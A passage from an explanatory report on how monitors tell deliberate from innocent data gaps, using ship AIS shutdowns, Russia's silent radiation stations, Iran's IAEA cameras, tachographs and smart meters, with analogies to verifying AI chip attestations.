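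The labels have a weakness too, because they also come from AIS data. If a second company's satellites receive a ship's signal during a gap, the transponder was on and the crew was not hiding the ship by switching it off. If they receive nothing, the crew may have switched it off, or it may have broken. A gap meets all four conditions if the transponder works well for 12 hours and then loses power. A gap also meets them if the ship moves from an area of good reception to one of poor reception, since the rules are based only on where the gap began.

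The filters also discard many gaps that could be deliberate. A ship travelling at 10 knots could go 30 nautical miles into a foreign zone, fish for five hours and leave again within 11 hours, which would make the gap too short to count. The filters also exclude all coastal waters, where much of the world's fishing takes place.

Later work has confirmed how much the setting matters. In *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2024) found that gaps of all kinds hid 6 to 19 per cent of fishing activity in that region between 2017 and 2022. Only 11 to 16 per cent of the hidden activity came from deliberate disabling. Most of the rest had technical causes such as poor satellite coverage.

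*Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) applies deep learning to the same problem and still describes telling a shutdown from a missed reception as very challenging. Global Fishing Watch continues to use the four conditions of 2022. Its data guide, *Gaps*, warns that the reception map has not been updated past 2020, although satellite reception has improved significantly since then. Some areas that the rules exclude for poor reception may now have good enough reception to study.

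### Finding silent ships by radar

Radar satellites can detect a ship in darkness and through cloud, without a signal from its AIS transponder. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) analysed radar and optical images from 2017 to 2021. The images covered more than 15 per cent of the ocean, mostly coastal waters, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Neural networks detected ships, estimated their lengths and classified them as fishing or other vessels. The team then compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions.

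Paolo and colleagues found no matching AIS position for 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 per cent of other vessels. These figures are far higher than the 6 per cent in the 2022 study because they include vessels that never carried AIS, often legally, whereas Welch and colleagues counted only silences by vessels that normally broadcast. Some of the unmatched vessels may also have been broadcasting without being picked up. Most of the untracked cargo and energy vessels in Asia, for instance, were in areas with poor satellite reception.

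Radar works best for large ships, detecting more than 90 per cent of vessels 50 metres or longer and more than 70 per cent of those 25 metres long. Timing is a more serious limit. Two satellites together imaged a given place about every six days, so a 12-hour silence at a random time had about a one in 12 chance of including an image. With a single satellite, the chance is about one in 24.

A radar image shows that a ship of a certain size was present, but not which ship. To identify the ship, an investigator would have to match its length and position to a vessel that had stopped broadcasting nearby. Radar is therefore better at revealing areas with many untracked ships than at explaining a gap in one ship's broadcasts. In the Galápagos Marine Reserve, for example, Paolo and colleagues detected more than five untracked fishing vessels a week on average, a finding that would help a coast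 guard decide where to patrol.

### How authorities treat a gap

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions, treats missing AIS data as a reason to look further. Tankers carrying Iranian oil often disable their transponders to conceal port calls and transfers at sea. Mondaq's *OFAC issues updated guidance to shipping and maritime sector* lists this among OFAC's warning signs, usually alongside others such as false identity numbers, and reports that OFAC advises against relying on any single data point. When a deal involves high-risk areas, OFAC's *Sanctions Guidance for the Maritime Shipping Industry* encourages companies to check further that the cargo's documents show its true origin and destination.

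OFAC has also advised insurers to check the AIS history of oil tankers in the East China Sea for patterns over time, before offering cover or when they receive a claim, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Puts Shipping Community on Notice with Expanded Guidance on Sanctions Evasion*. The law firm adds that insurers should consider contract terms that describe disabling AIS as a sign of potentially prohibited activity. Winston & Strawn's *OFAC's New Sanctions Advisory Targets Maritime Industry* explains that these recommendations are not strict legal requirements, though a company that follows them may receive a smaller penalty if a violation occurs.

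Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking services, quotes official guidance that a ship should document the circumstances if it disables AIS because of a legitimate safety concern.

European fisheries law is stricter, because switching off AIS without a valid reason is itself an offence. The authority only has to prove that the vessel switched it off deliberately and without justification, not that it fished illegally. Spain applied this rule to vessels that had fished near Argentina between 2018 and 2021. The campaign group Oceana had used Global Fishing Watch data to identify 27 Spanish vessels that had stopped broadcasting. *Resolución del procedimiento administrativo sancionador 22-470-0160* (2023), one of the penalty decisions by Spain's merchant shipping authority, the Dirección General de la Marina Mercante, records that the European Commission forwarded Oceana's report to Spain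 in June 2021.

Spain carried out its own analysis and fined 25 of the 27 vessels between €15,000 and €60,000 each, according to Mongabay's *Spain sanctions fishing vessels for illegally going dark near Argentine waters* (2024). Oceana's campaign leader, Marla Valentine, thought the government had probably found legitimate reasons for the other two. Oceana (2023) counted more than 1,200 times when the fined vessels stopped broadcasting for at least 24 hours without justification. That is an average of about 48 times per vessel, so accidents are unlikely to explain the pattern.

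The fines seem to have had some effect. By January 2024, at least five of the fined vessels were fishing in the area and none had switched off AIS again, although only a month had passed. Milko Schvartzman, an Argentine conservation expert, told Mongabay that such sums were a "penny" for large companies.

EU rules that took effect in January 2024 also require captains to notify the authorities before any shutdown. This makes an unannounced shutdown easier to judge, since a captain can no longer invent a safety reason afterwards. Captains still can't give notice of a sudden breakdown, so someone has to examine the equipment or its repair record.

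Enforcement remains limited. Oceana (2025) found that 464 Spanish vessels repeatedly stopped broadcasting in 2024, for a total of 132,420 hours, or about 12 days per vessel. It reported 50 of the vessels to the government and noted that very few European cases had led to penalties.

### Two silences that other evidence explained

The *Oyang 77*, a Korean-flagged fishing vessel, shows how an authority can get from suspicion to proof. Welch's *When fishing boats go dark at sea, they're often committing crimes* describes how the crew switched off the ship's transponder at the edge of Argentina's zone at 2 a.m. on 10 January 2019, and the ship reappeared on the high seas at 9 p.m. the next day. This happened nine times in January and February. A faulty transponder would be unlikely to fail at the same border each time and recover only after the ship was back outside the zone.

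Even so, the AIS record could not show what the ship did while it was silent. Proof came during the ninth silence, when it was seen fishing without permission inside Argentina's zone. The coast guard intercepted it and escorted it to port. The owners later had to pay a fine, and the authorities confiscated the fishing gear.

Welch and colleagues describe another case, in which the evidence pointed to a lawful explanation. A fishing vessel switched off its own transponder but left one running on its fishing gear. The signal from the gear showed that the vessel had met a refrigerated cargo ship, and the flag state confirmed that a transshipment had taken place. Investigators worry about this kind of transfer, but both ships had permission to make it.

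## Nuclear monitoring stations and cameras that stopped reporting

International nuclear inspectors have less power than a coast guard, which can board a ship that stops transmitting, or a shipping authority, which can fine the ship's owner. The governments they monitor usually control the site, electricity and communications that the monitoring equipment needs. In 2019, Russian radiation stations stopped sending data after an explosion, and in 2021, a recording disappeared from an Iranian workshop. Neither dispute ended with an agreed explanation.

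### Russia's radiation stations in August 2019

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects data from a worldwide network for detecting secret nuclear tests. The network is designed to include 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive substances. *Xenon-133 Coverage of Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* reports that the designers estimated these stations would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a nuclear explosion within ten days. Each station sends Vienna a daily spectrum, a measurement of the gamma rays from its sample. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) explains that scientists can use the spectrum to identify the substances and often the process that produced them.

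Russia's Defence Ministry operates the stations in Russia. It was also responsible for the missile test near Nyonoksa, in the Arkhangelsk region, that ended in an explosion on 8 August 2019. The explosion killed at least five people and released radioactive particles. The ministry therefore controlled both the test and the nearest stations that could analyse the particles.

A Reuters report in The Fiji Times gives the dates when four stations stopped reporting. It compares them with a simulation of the radioactive cloud that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published.

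| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Explosion near Nyonoksa |
| 10 August | Dubna and Kirov, the two nearest stations, stop sending data. The simulated cloud reaches Dubna that day and Kirov the next |
| 13 August | Zalesovo and Bilibino, both in Siberia, stop. The simulated cloud reaches Zalesovo that day, but Bilibino is outside the map |
| 18 August | Zerbo says the CTBTO is addressing technical problems at two stations |
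| 19 August | The CTBTO passes on Russia's explanation, "communication and network issues" |
| 20 August | Bilibino and a fifth station, Peleduy, are working again |
| 21 August | Dubna and Kirov are still disconnected |

RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported the two restarts. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, reported that Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected, which means they had sent no data for at least 11 days. Bilibino's outage lasted about a week. A restart doesn't show that the missing measurements ever reached Vienna, and press reports from that week don't establish whether they did.

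Russian officials first blamed a signal failure. Foreign Ministry representatives then argued that Russia was not obliged to share the data. The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019).

### Separate faults, a shared fault or a deliberate block

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, calculated the odds that the stations had failed by chance. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, summarises the finding that it was "extraordinarily unlikely" that five stations would independently stop reporting within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby radiological accident.

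A simple calculation with an assumed failure rate gives a similar answer. Russia had seven radionuclide stations in the network, according to Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. Suppose that each fails to deliver data on 5 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five stations are silent on a given day is:

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 6 in a million

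But Russia blamed communications and networks, not separate breakdowns at the five stations. One network fault could stop several stations from reporting, just as one host crash stops eight chips. If such a fault happened once every ten years and lasted a week, about one day in 520 would fall during an outage. That is about 300 times as often as five independent failures would coincide. The calculation for independent failures therefore rules out separate breakdowns but does little to test Russia's explanation.

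The pattern of the outages is better evidence against a shared fault. The stations stopped in two stages, three days apart, and three of the first four stopped at about the time the simulated cloud would have arrived. Meduza reports that two stations away from the cloud's path, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, kept working throughout. The argument that Russia did not have to share data also fits a deliberate block better than a fault, because an operator with a broken network would not need that argument.

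Bilibino fits less well, since it was outside the simulated area. An operator might have switched it off as a precaution, or it might have had a real fault. Overall, the evidence favours a deliberate block, but it is circumstantial.

Despite the silence, four other stations in the network detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. Russia's own weather service later listed four radioactive isotopes detected in the nearby city of Severodvinsk: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. Pollack explains that these confirm nuclear fission was involved but reveal little else. Fuller measurements might have helped foreign governments work out the design of the missile's engine. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a US research group, thought Russia probably wanted to prevent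 this.

Records from inside the stations could have helped narrow down why they stopped reporting. Anne Pellegrino, also of the James Martin Center, told the German broadcaster DW that the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results. If so, their stored spectra and equipment logs would show that the detectors had power and worked normally, which would rule out a breakdown of the stations themselves. As with the server whose reports were blocked, these records would not show whether the network had failed or somebody had switched it off.

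If each station digitally signed its spectra when it recorded them, the CTBTO could also check that nobody had altered the delayed data. Without stored spectra, the air filters would be the next best evidence, but they lose value quickly because half of any barium-140 decays in about 13 days and half of any strontium-91 in about 10 hours.

The CTBTO had no power to demand any of this. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but it had not entered into force. The outages damaged confidence in Russia's cooperation, but their cause has not been publicly proven. Governments that signed the treaty may know more, because they can see data from monitoring stations in Mongolia and China, which the cloud may have passed.

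### The missing recording at Karaj

Iran had a workshop in Karaj, a city about 40 kilometres from Tehran, for making parts of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had four cameras there under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Inspectors wanted continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing relevant had changed between two inspections. Without it, they could not be sure that Iran had declared every part it made.

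The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to the camera recordings. Iran and the IAEA agreed that the cameras would keep running and that Iran would store the data, so that inspectors could reconstruct events if Iran returned to the deal. Iran let this agreement lapse in June but indicated informally that the equipment was still working.

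An apparent attack hit the workshop on 23 June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran at first suggested that it had foiled the sabotage, but satellite images showed pieces of the roof missing, as Bloomberg (2021) reported. Iran then removed all four cameras.

The IAEA asked about the cameras on 9 July and again on 12 August. Inspectors saw them on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the attack. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that one camera was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two seemed intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining the data. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

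Iran's explanations changed over the following months. In September, Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, said the cameras were no longer needed because other countries had not kept their side of the deal, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. In October, Iran told the IAEA that it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. In December, Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) reported an Iranian official's claim that the attack had destroyed the missing memory.

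The last explanation is possible, but the remains of the camera count against it. The IAEA reported on 19 November 2021 that they included no fragment of the recorder or the storage medium. An explosion that wrecked both would probably have left some debris. Somebody might have cleared the debris away, or Iranian investigators might have kept the recorder as evidence. Iran might also have hidden it because the footage showed something it did not want inspectors to see. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in December that he doubted the footage was missing, Business Recorder reported.

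An immediate visit would have been the best way to find out. Inspectors could have photographed the debris where it fell, compared the damage on the four cameras and looked for parts of the recorder. After Iran had held the remains for ten weeks, inspectors could no longer tell from them who had removed what.

The dispute over the recorder also drew attention away from a larger gap in monitoring. The IAEA had been unable to replace storage media in Iran since 25 May, so the missing storage medium probably held about a month of footage. The workshop then had no cameras for another six months. Iran may have had no part in the attack, but it decided how long the workshop went without cameras.

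### The terms on which the cameras returned

On 12 September 2021, Iran agreed to let the IAEA service its monitoring equipment. Inspectors serviced equipment across the country later that month, but Iran refused them access to the Karaj workshop, according to the IAEA's report of 26 September 2021. They could not install new cameras there or check whether production had resumed. Iran refused two more requests in October, arguing that the agreement did not cover Karaj.

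Iran's theory that the cameras had helped the attackers gave it a security reason for refusing. Grossi rejected the theory, pointing out that the cameras were a commercial model that the IAEA checked on delivery and then kept under its own surveillance. He offered to let Iranian officials examine them while inspectors watched.

A similar offer became part of the settlement. The United States had threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors, its main decision-making body, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. On 15 December, the two sides agreed to terms that the IAEA published the same day:

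- The IAEA would give Iran a sample camera and technical information, for its security and judicial officials to analyse in the presence of inspectors.
- The IAEA would install replacement cameras at Karaj before the end of December.
- Both sides would keep working on other unresolved questions about Iran's nuclear activities.

The terms did not require Iran to produce the missing recorder or to let the IAEA see the new footage. Iran said the new recordings would stay under joint seal (Sinaiee, 2021, *Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'*).

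The new cameras had been at the Karaj workshop for only weeks when Iran told the IAEA, on 19 January 2022, that it would make the parts at a new site in Esfahan instead, according to Sawt Beirut International (2022). The IAEA installed cameras there too. In its report of 9 June 2022, the IAEA concluded that it could not rule out that Iran had made parts at Karaj before the December cameras were installed, and that it could no longer recover a complete record.

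### The removals of 2022

Iran openly ordered the next interruption. On 8 June 2022, the Board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). The same day, Iran told the IAEA to remove the equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. Inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter, and stored them under seal. *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* (World Nuclear News) reports that about 40 cameras remained under Iran's separate, older safeguards agreement.

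Inspectors did not have to investigate why these cameras stopped, but knowing the reason did not help them find out what happened afterwards. The IAEA estimated that it could still check Iran's declarations if the cameras returned within three to four weeks, but they did not return in that time.

By September 2022, more than 12 weeks had passed. The IAEA reported on 7 September that to rebuild its knowledge it would need all of Iran's production records, extra inspection powers, and confirmation that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a US research group, noted that the IAEA would have about a year and a half of video to review. Even if Iran cooperated fully, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

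The IAEA (2025) reported that it would be impossible to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

### Iran after the 2025 war

Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants. On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan). The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the campaign. The 12 days of attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

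Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA (UN News, 2025). An agreement in Cairo that September was supposed to restart inspections, but Iran took no steps to implement it and then declared it void (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*).

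The bombing gave Iran a real reason for some of the silence, since inspectors could not have visited the sites during the attacks and some material may lie under rubble. That reason has become less convincing with time, especially for sites that inspectors could safely visit. But without a visit, the IAEA cannot tell whether the uranium is buried or Iran has moved it.

By June 2026, the IAEA could not state the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since February (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). The dispute returned to the UN Security Council in September (Arete News, 2026, *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap*).

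By 13 November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

### Preventing gaps and re-measuring afterwards

The IAEA tries to prevent a single failure from leaving a gap in its record. A seal can show whether anyone has opened a container even when the power fails. In Iran, the IAEA and the Iranian government both sealed the stored recordings, so neither could open them without the other noticing.

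Overlapping devices give further protection. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes a dual system in which two devices, such as a seal and a camera, cover the same item but do not fail in the same way. If each were out of action 2 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be out only 0.04 per cent of the time. The four cameras at Karaj did not give this protection, because one attack and one decision by Iran put them all out of use.

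Where data are stored also affects how much can be lost. The IAEA requires equipment that does not regularly transmit to Vienna to be serviced at least every three months. If the cameras at Karaj had sent their footage out every hour, the attack would have destroyed at most an hour of it. Iran's decision to keep the recordings inside the country made a much larger loss possible.

When these precautions fail, inspectors can balance the accounts again, as they do at bulk plants, by comparing a new measurement with the expected stock:

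expected stock = last verified stock + declared production − declared use and losses

This works well for uranium, which inspectors can weigh and analyse. In August 2022, two months after the cameras came down, the IAEA could still estimate Iran's enriched uranium at 3,941 kilograms, because it had regular access to the enrichment plants and could measure the product after Iran removed it from the machines.

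The comparison is much weaker for centrifuge parts. If Iran made 1,000 rotor tubes during a gap, declared 800 and hid the other 200, inspectors would find the 800 they expected. They could look for inconsistencies in Iran's raw material purchases or production records, but Iran supplies most of those records. Outside evidence may help only a little. During the gap in monitoring, the IAEA used satellite images to establish that Iran's heavy water plant was operating, but could not tell from them how much it produced.

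After a long gap in attestations, an inspector could count the AI chips again, as the IAEA can weigh uranium, but the count would not show what the chips had computed during that time.

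## Tachographs and electricity meters that record their own interruptions

Tachographs and smart electricity meters, like AI chips, stay in the hands of the people they monitor. A tachograph records how long a lorry driver works and rests, and a smart meter records how much electricity a customer uses. Both can lose power or break for innocent reasons, but people also tamper with them because a false record saves money. Their designers expected interruptions and made each device record when it was interrupted and, as far as possible, why.

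### Events and faults

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) divides abnormal operation of a digital tachograph into events, which may result from an attempt at fraud, and faults, which may result from a malfunction. The tachograph's main parts are a motion sensor, usually at the gearbox, and a recorder in the cab. The driver inserts a personal card, so the recorder can link each entry to a person.

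*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) contains the technical details. The table gives the rules as they stood before the Commission changed them in 2021. The innocent causes are inferences.

| Record | What triggers it | Possible innocent cause | What the recorder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply interruption (event) | The recorder or sensor loses power for more than 200 milliseconds | Loose wire, disconnected battery | Longest on each of the last 10 days with one; five longest in 365 days |
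| Motion data error (event) | Data from the sensor stop, or fail a check that they are genuine and unaltered | Damaged cable | Same |
| Vehicle motion conflict (event) | The sensor and the satellite receiver disagree about the lorry's movement | Failing sensor | Same |
| Security breach attempt (event) | Anything else that affects the security of the equipment | Depends on the type | 10 most recent of each type |
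| Sensor fault (fault) | The recorder finds that the sensor has failed | Worn-out sensor | 10 most recent, and the first since the last calibration |

Each entry includes the start time, the end time if there is one, and the cards in the recorder. For the first three events, the recorder also stores how many similar events occurred that day. After a power cut, it may wait until the power returns to write the entry. The brief drop in voltage when the engine starts doesn't count, which removes a common false alarm. The stored data must survive almost a year without outside power, so disconnecting the battery doesn't erase them.

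The two classes, events and faults, describe what may have happened, but neither proves or rules out cheating. A flat battery produces an event even though nobody cheated, and a driver who deliberately damages the sensor may produce a fault. A broken cable could plausibly produce both. The classes still help an officer decide which explanation to test first.

Because storage is limited, ten new security breach attempts of one type would push an older one out of memory. The rule that keeps the five longest events of the year is harder to defeat, since a driver trying to displace a six-hour power interruption would have to create five longer ones. Where storage is limited, an inspector of AI chips could apply the same rule to gaps in attestations and also keep a running total of the time missing.

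When a tachograph breaks down, the 2014 regulation requires the company to have it repaired as soon as circumstances permit, and on the road if the lorry can't return to base within a week. Until then, the driver must still write down the missing hours and sign them. Handwritten records are much easier to falsify, but they commit the driver to an account that an officer can compare with fuel receipts or delivery times.

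### How satellite speed exposes a blocked sensor

A driver who wants to hide driving time has to make the motion sensor report that the lorry is standing still. One well-known method is to hold a strong magnet against the sensor. The sensor stays powered and keeps communicating, so the recorder may detect no fault in the connection. To catch the tampering, the recorder needs another source of information about whether the lorry is moving.

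Newer tachographs, called smart tachographs, have a satellite receiver for this purpose. The European Commission specifies the comparison step by step:

1. At least every 10 seconds, the recorder calculates the difference between the satellite speed and the sensor speed, ignoring the sign.
2. It collects the differences from the last five minutes of movement, which gives at least 30 values.
3. It discards the highest 20 per cent and averages the rest. (The regulation calls the result a median, but it is a trimmed mean.)
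4. It records a vehicle motion conflict if the result stays above 10 kilometres an hour for five uninterrupted minutes of movement.

Suppose a lorry is travelling at 80 kilometres an hour with a blocked sensor that reports zero. Every difference between the satellite speed and the sensor speed is 80, so the average is 80 and the recorder logs a conflict. Now suppose the sensor works, but poor reception makes five of the 30 satellite speeds wrong by 60 kilometres an hour and the others wrong by 2. The recorder discards the six largest differences, including all five bad ones, and the average is 2. The method therefore tolerates brief errors but misses tampering that lasts less than five minutes. This compromise is sensible because a driver gains little from hiding such a short time.

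The comparison stops when there is no satellite position, so a driver could jam the satellite signal and block the sensor at the same time. The recorder logs a missing position as a separate event, but only after more than three hours of accumulated driving time. If the blocked sensor makes the recorder count the driving as rest, that time may never accumulate. The regulation allows but doesn't require makers to add other independent motion sources, which could close this loophole.

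The driver can also suspend the comparison by declaring that the lorry is on a ferry or train, or is doing work outside the driving rules. Without the ferry exception, a lorry on a moving ferry would appear to have a broken sensor. The recorder stores the time of each declaration for at least a year, so an officer can check it against the ferry ticket. An operator of AI chips who declares maintenance in advance should likewise have to leave a record that someone can check afterwards.

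Smart tachographs provide a further check by recording the lorry's position at the start and end of each working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. Newer ones also record border crossings, loading and unloading. If a lorry ends one day in Lyon and begins the next in Turin, but its tachograph shows a night of uninterrupted rest, either a train carried it or someone drove it without the tachograph recording the drive.

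### Remote reading at the roadside

Officers can't stop every lorry, so a smart tachograph sends them a short summary by radio on request. The tachograph refreshes this summary every 60 seconds while the ignition is on, and encrypts and signs it. The officer points an antenna at the windscreen from the roadside or from a police car, and the lorry doesn't have to slow down.

The summary covers the latest security breach attempt, the longest power interruption, sensor faults, motion data errors, motion conflicts, driving without a valid card, recent calibrations and a few other items, but it doesn't identify the driver. Several items are only yes-or-no flags. The flag for motion data errors, for example, is positive if the recorder logged at least one such error in the last 10 days on which they occurred. A lorry may therefore keep showing a positive flag after its cable is repaired.

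The European Commission describes remote reading as a "pre-filter" that doesn't replace a formal inspection. Under the 2014 regulation, a remote reading may "in no case" lead to automatic fines or penalties, and can only help an officer decide whether to stop the lorry. Officers must delete the data within three hours unless the data indicate possible manipulation, and must delete even those data if the roadside check doesn't confirm it.

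These rules protect honest drivers from being flagged because of a loose wire. They also make the system harder to evaluate, because an authority that deletes the clean readings can't recheck them when it later discovers a manipulated lorry.

When a lorry doesn't respond, the officer faces the same problem as with a silent chip. Disconnecting or deliberately masking the antenna is itself a legal violation. In workshop tests, the antenna must respond more than 99 per cent of the time at distances of 2 to 10 metres, so repeated silence at close range would be suspicious in a lorry known to have a smart tachograph. Silence is less informative on the road because of traffic, distance and the angle of the antenna, and older tachographs can't respond at all.

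The recorder logs an event if its radio unit fails to acknowledge data after more than three attempts. This would reveal a cut cable between the two, but probably not metal placed over the antenna, since the radio unit would still be receiving data from the recorder.

### What the physical inspection adds

An officer who stops the lorry can download the full records, look at the seals and ask the driver to explain each event. If the officer reasonably suspects fraud, they can send the lorry to an authorised workshop to test whether the tachograph works, stores data correctly and is calibrated correctly. The workshop can also search for a manipulation device. Carrying such a device is illegal even if nobody can prove when the driver used it, and officers may remove it as evidence.

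This last rule makes cases much easier to prove. A motion conflict recorded at 02:00 shows only that two measurements disagreed, but finding a hidden switch wired to the sensor would explain why. A similar rule for AI chips could prohibit equipment whose only purpose is to imitate a chip's attestations, so an inspector who found it would not need to work out what caused each gap.

Seals help show whether anyone has interfered with a tachograph between inspections. Normally only approved workshops and trained officers may break them, unless a vehicle repair requires it. After such a repair, the lorry must carry a written statement of when and why the seal was broken, and a workshop must replace the seal within seven days. A workshop must also inspect every tachograph at least every two years. It checks the seals, looks for traces of manipulation devices and measures the tyres, because a wrong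 tyre size would make every recorded speed and distance slightly wrong even if the tachograph had no fault.

The workshops are a weak point. A workshop card puts the recorder into calibration mode, in which it doesn't log power interruptions, motion data errors or motion conflicts. Technicians need this mode to disconnect the sensor for repair without triggering alarms, but a dishonest workshop could use it to fit a manipulation device. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) listed fraudulent or negligent workshops among the causes of tachograph fraud.

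The law now requires an audit of each workshop's procedures at least every two years, and unannounced technical audits of at least 10 per cent of workshops a year. At that minimum, the average workshop would have an unannounced audit once a decade. Companies that repair AI chips for the operator would need similar audits, perhaps more often, because an inspector would rely on their word that a chip was dead.

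### How often inspectors find manipulation

The 2011 assessment gives the broadest figures, though they are old. In 2007 and 2008, EU countries reported about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or about 3 per cent. British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their checks.

Neither figure is the share of all lorries with a manipulated tachograph. The 3 per cent includes simpler offences, such as driving without a card or with someone else's, and one lorry can account for several. Most tachographs at the time were older models that recorded on waxed paper discs. The British figure may reflect more cheating, better-trained officers or better choices of which lorries to stop.

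The effect of those choices can be large. Suppose 2 per cent of all lorries have a manipulated tachograph, and officers find manipulation in 15 per cent of those they stop. The two figures are consistent if officers are about nine times as likely to stop a manipulated lorry as an honest one:

(15 ÷ 85) ÷ (2 ÷ 98) ≈ 8.6

The Commission's staff warned against extrapolating from targeted checks to the whole fleet. They assumed that 2 per cent of the fleet was in breach of the tachograph rules, which they put at 45,000 vehicles. But 2 per cent of the six million vehicles with tachographs would be 120,000, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guess.

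Later figures don't establish the rate either. The European Parliament published a summary of a Commission report from before June 2019, in which recording equipment offences made up 11 per cent of all offences detected, up from 10 per cent in the previous report. According to the summary, manipulation had also risen compared with other roadside offences. Those are shares of offences, so they can rise because officers look harder for manipulation or because other offences become less common.

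*Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, from the European roads policing network ROADPOL, reports a violation rate of 26.93 per cent for freight vehicles during a control week in the Covid pandemic. That rate covers violations of every kind, including those involving the condition of the vehicle or its load, so it does not mean that a quarter of lorries had manipulated tachographs.

Remote reading of tachographs should raise the share of stopped lorries that turn out to be in breach, but the evidence is weak. The European Labour Authority's *DSRC-RP Technology for Remote Enforcement of Smart Tachograph* (2025) describes a reader that shows an officer a red or green signal and sounds an alarm for red. Officers told the manufacturer, Continental, that they found more infringements, especially very serious ones, among lorries stopped after a scan. Continental wrote the description and acknowledges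 that no quantitative assessment is available yet.

Coverage is also incomplete. Trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* reports that authorities were supposed to use remote readers from 19 August 2024, but some countries did not yet have suitable equipment. Second-generation smart tachographs send 25 items of data, compared with 19 for the first generation, so the same reader receives less data from an older lorry.

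Trans.info reported that during a week of joint European checks, inspectors used the readers to choose which lorries to examine. At some sites, they checked only lorries registered in countries whose officers were present. That probably made enforcement easier, but a hit rate from those sites would depend on where the lorries were registered as well as on the remote signal.

To measure how well the readers work, an authority would have to stop a random sample of lorries with green signals too. Stopping only lorries with red signals can show how many alarms were false, but not how many manipulated lorries the readers missed. The 2014 regulation still allows random stops alongside remote selection.

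### Smart meters and the last gasp

A smart meter measures electricity use over short periods, often 15 minutes to an hour, and sends the readings to the utility. When the power fails, many models use a capacitor or small battery to send one final message, known as a last gasp. When power returns, the meter reports again and can include how long the outage lasted.

A meter's "last gasp", the message it sends when it loses power, helps distinguish a power loss from a communication fault. If a meter goes silent without a last gasp and later delivers normal readings for the missing hours, the fault was probably in communication. If the meter and its neighbours all send last gasps, the local supply has probably failed. A last gasp from one meter alone could mean a broken wire to that home, work by an electrician or someone disconnecting the meter to tamper with it.

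A missing last gasp is weaker evidence. In a large power cut, hundreds of meters transmit at once and some messages are lost. Where meters relay one another's messages, the relaying meters may have lost power too. AI servers could send a similar message from a small energy reserve, but the utility's experience suggests that an inspector should expect many of these messages to be lost in large outages, which are the ones an operator can most easily prove.

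Meters can also have a switch that logs when somebody opens the cover and a sensor that detects strong magnetic fields, since a magnet can disturb the measurement in some designs. Both alarms can have innocent causes, such as authorised electrical work, a loose cover or a magnetic field from nearby equipment. The utility can compare the time of the alarm with its work orders and check whether recorded consumption fell afterwards. A cover alarm followed by a lasting drop of 60 per cent is far more suspicious than the alarm alone, though the residents may have gone away or installed solar panels.

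Neither alarm detects a wire that draws electricity from the supply before the meter. The meter works correctly with its cover closed, but it doesn't measure the stolen power.

### Comparing the meters with the supply

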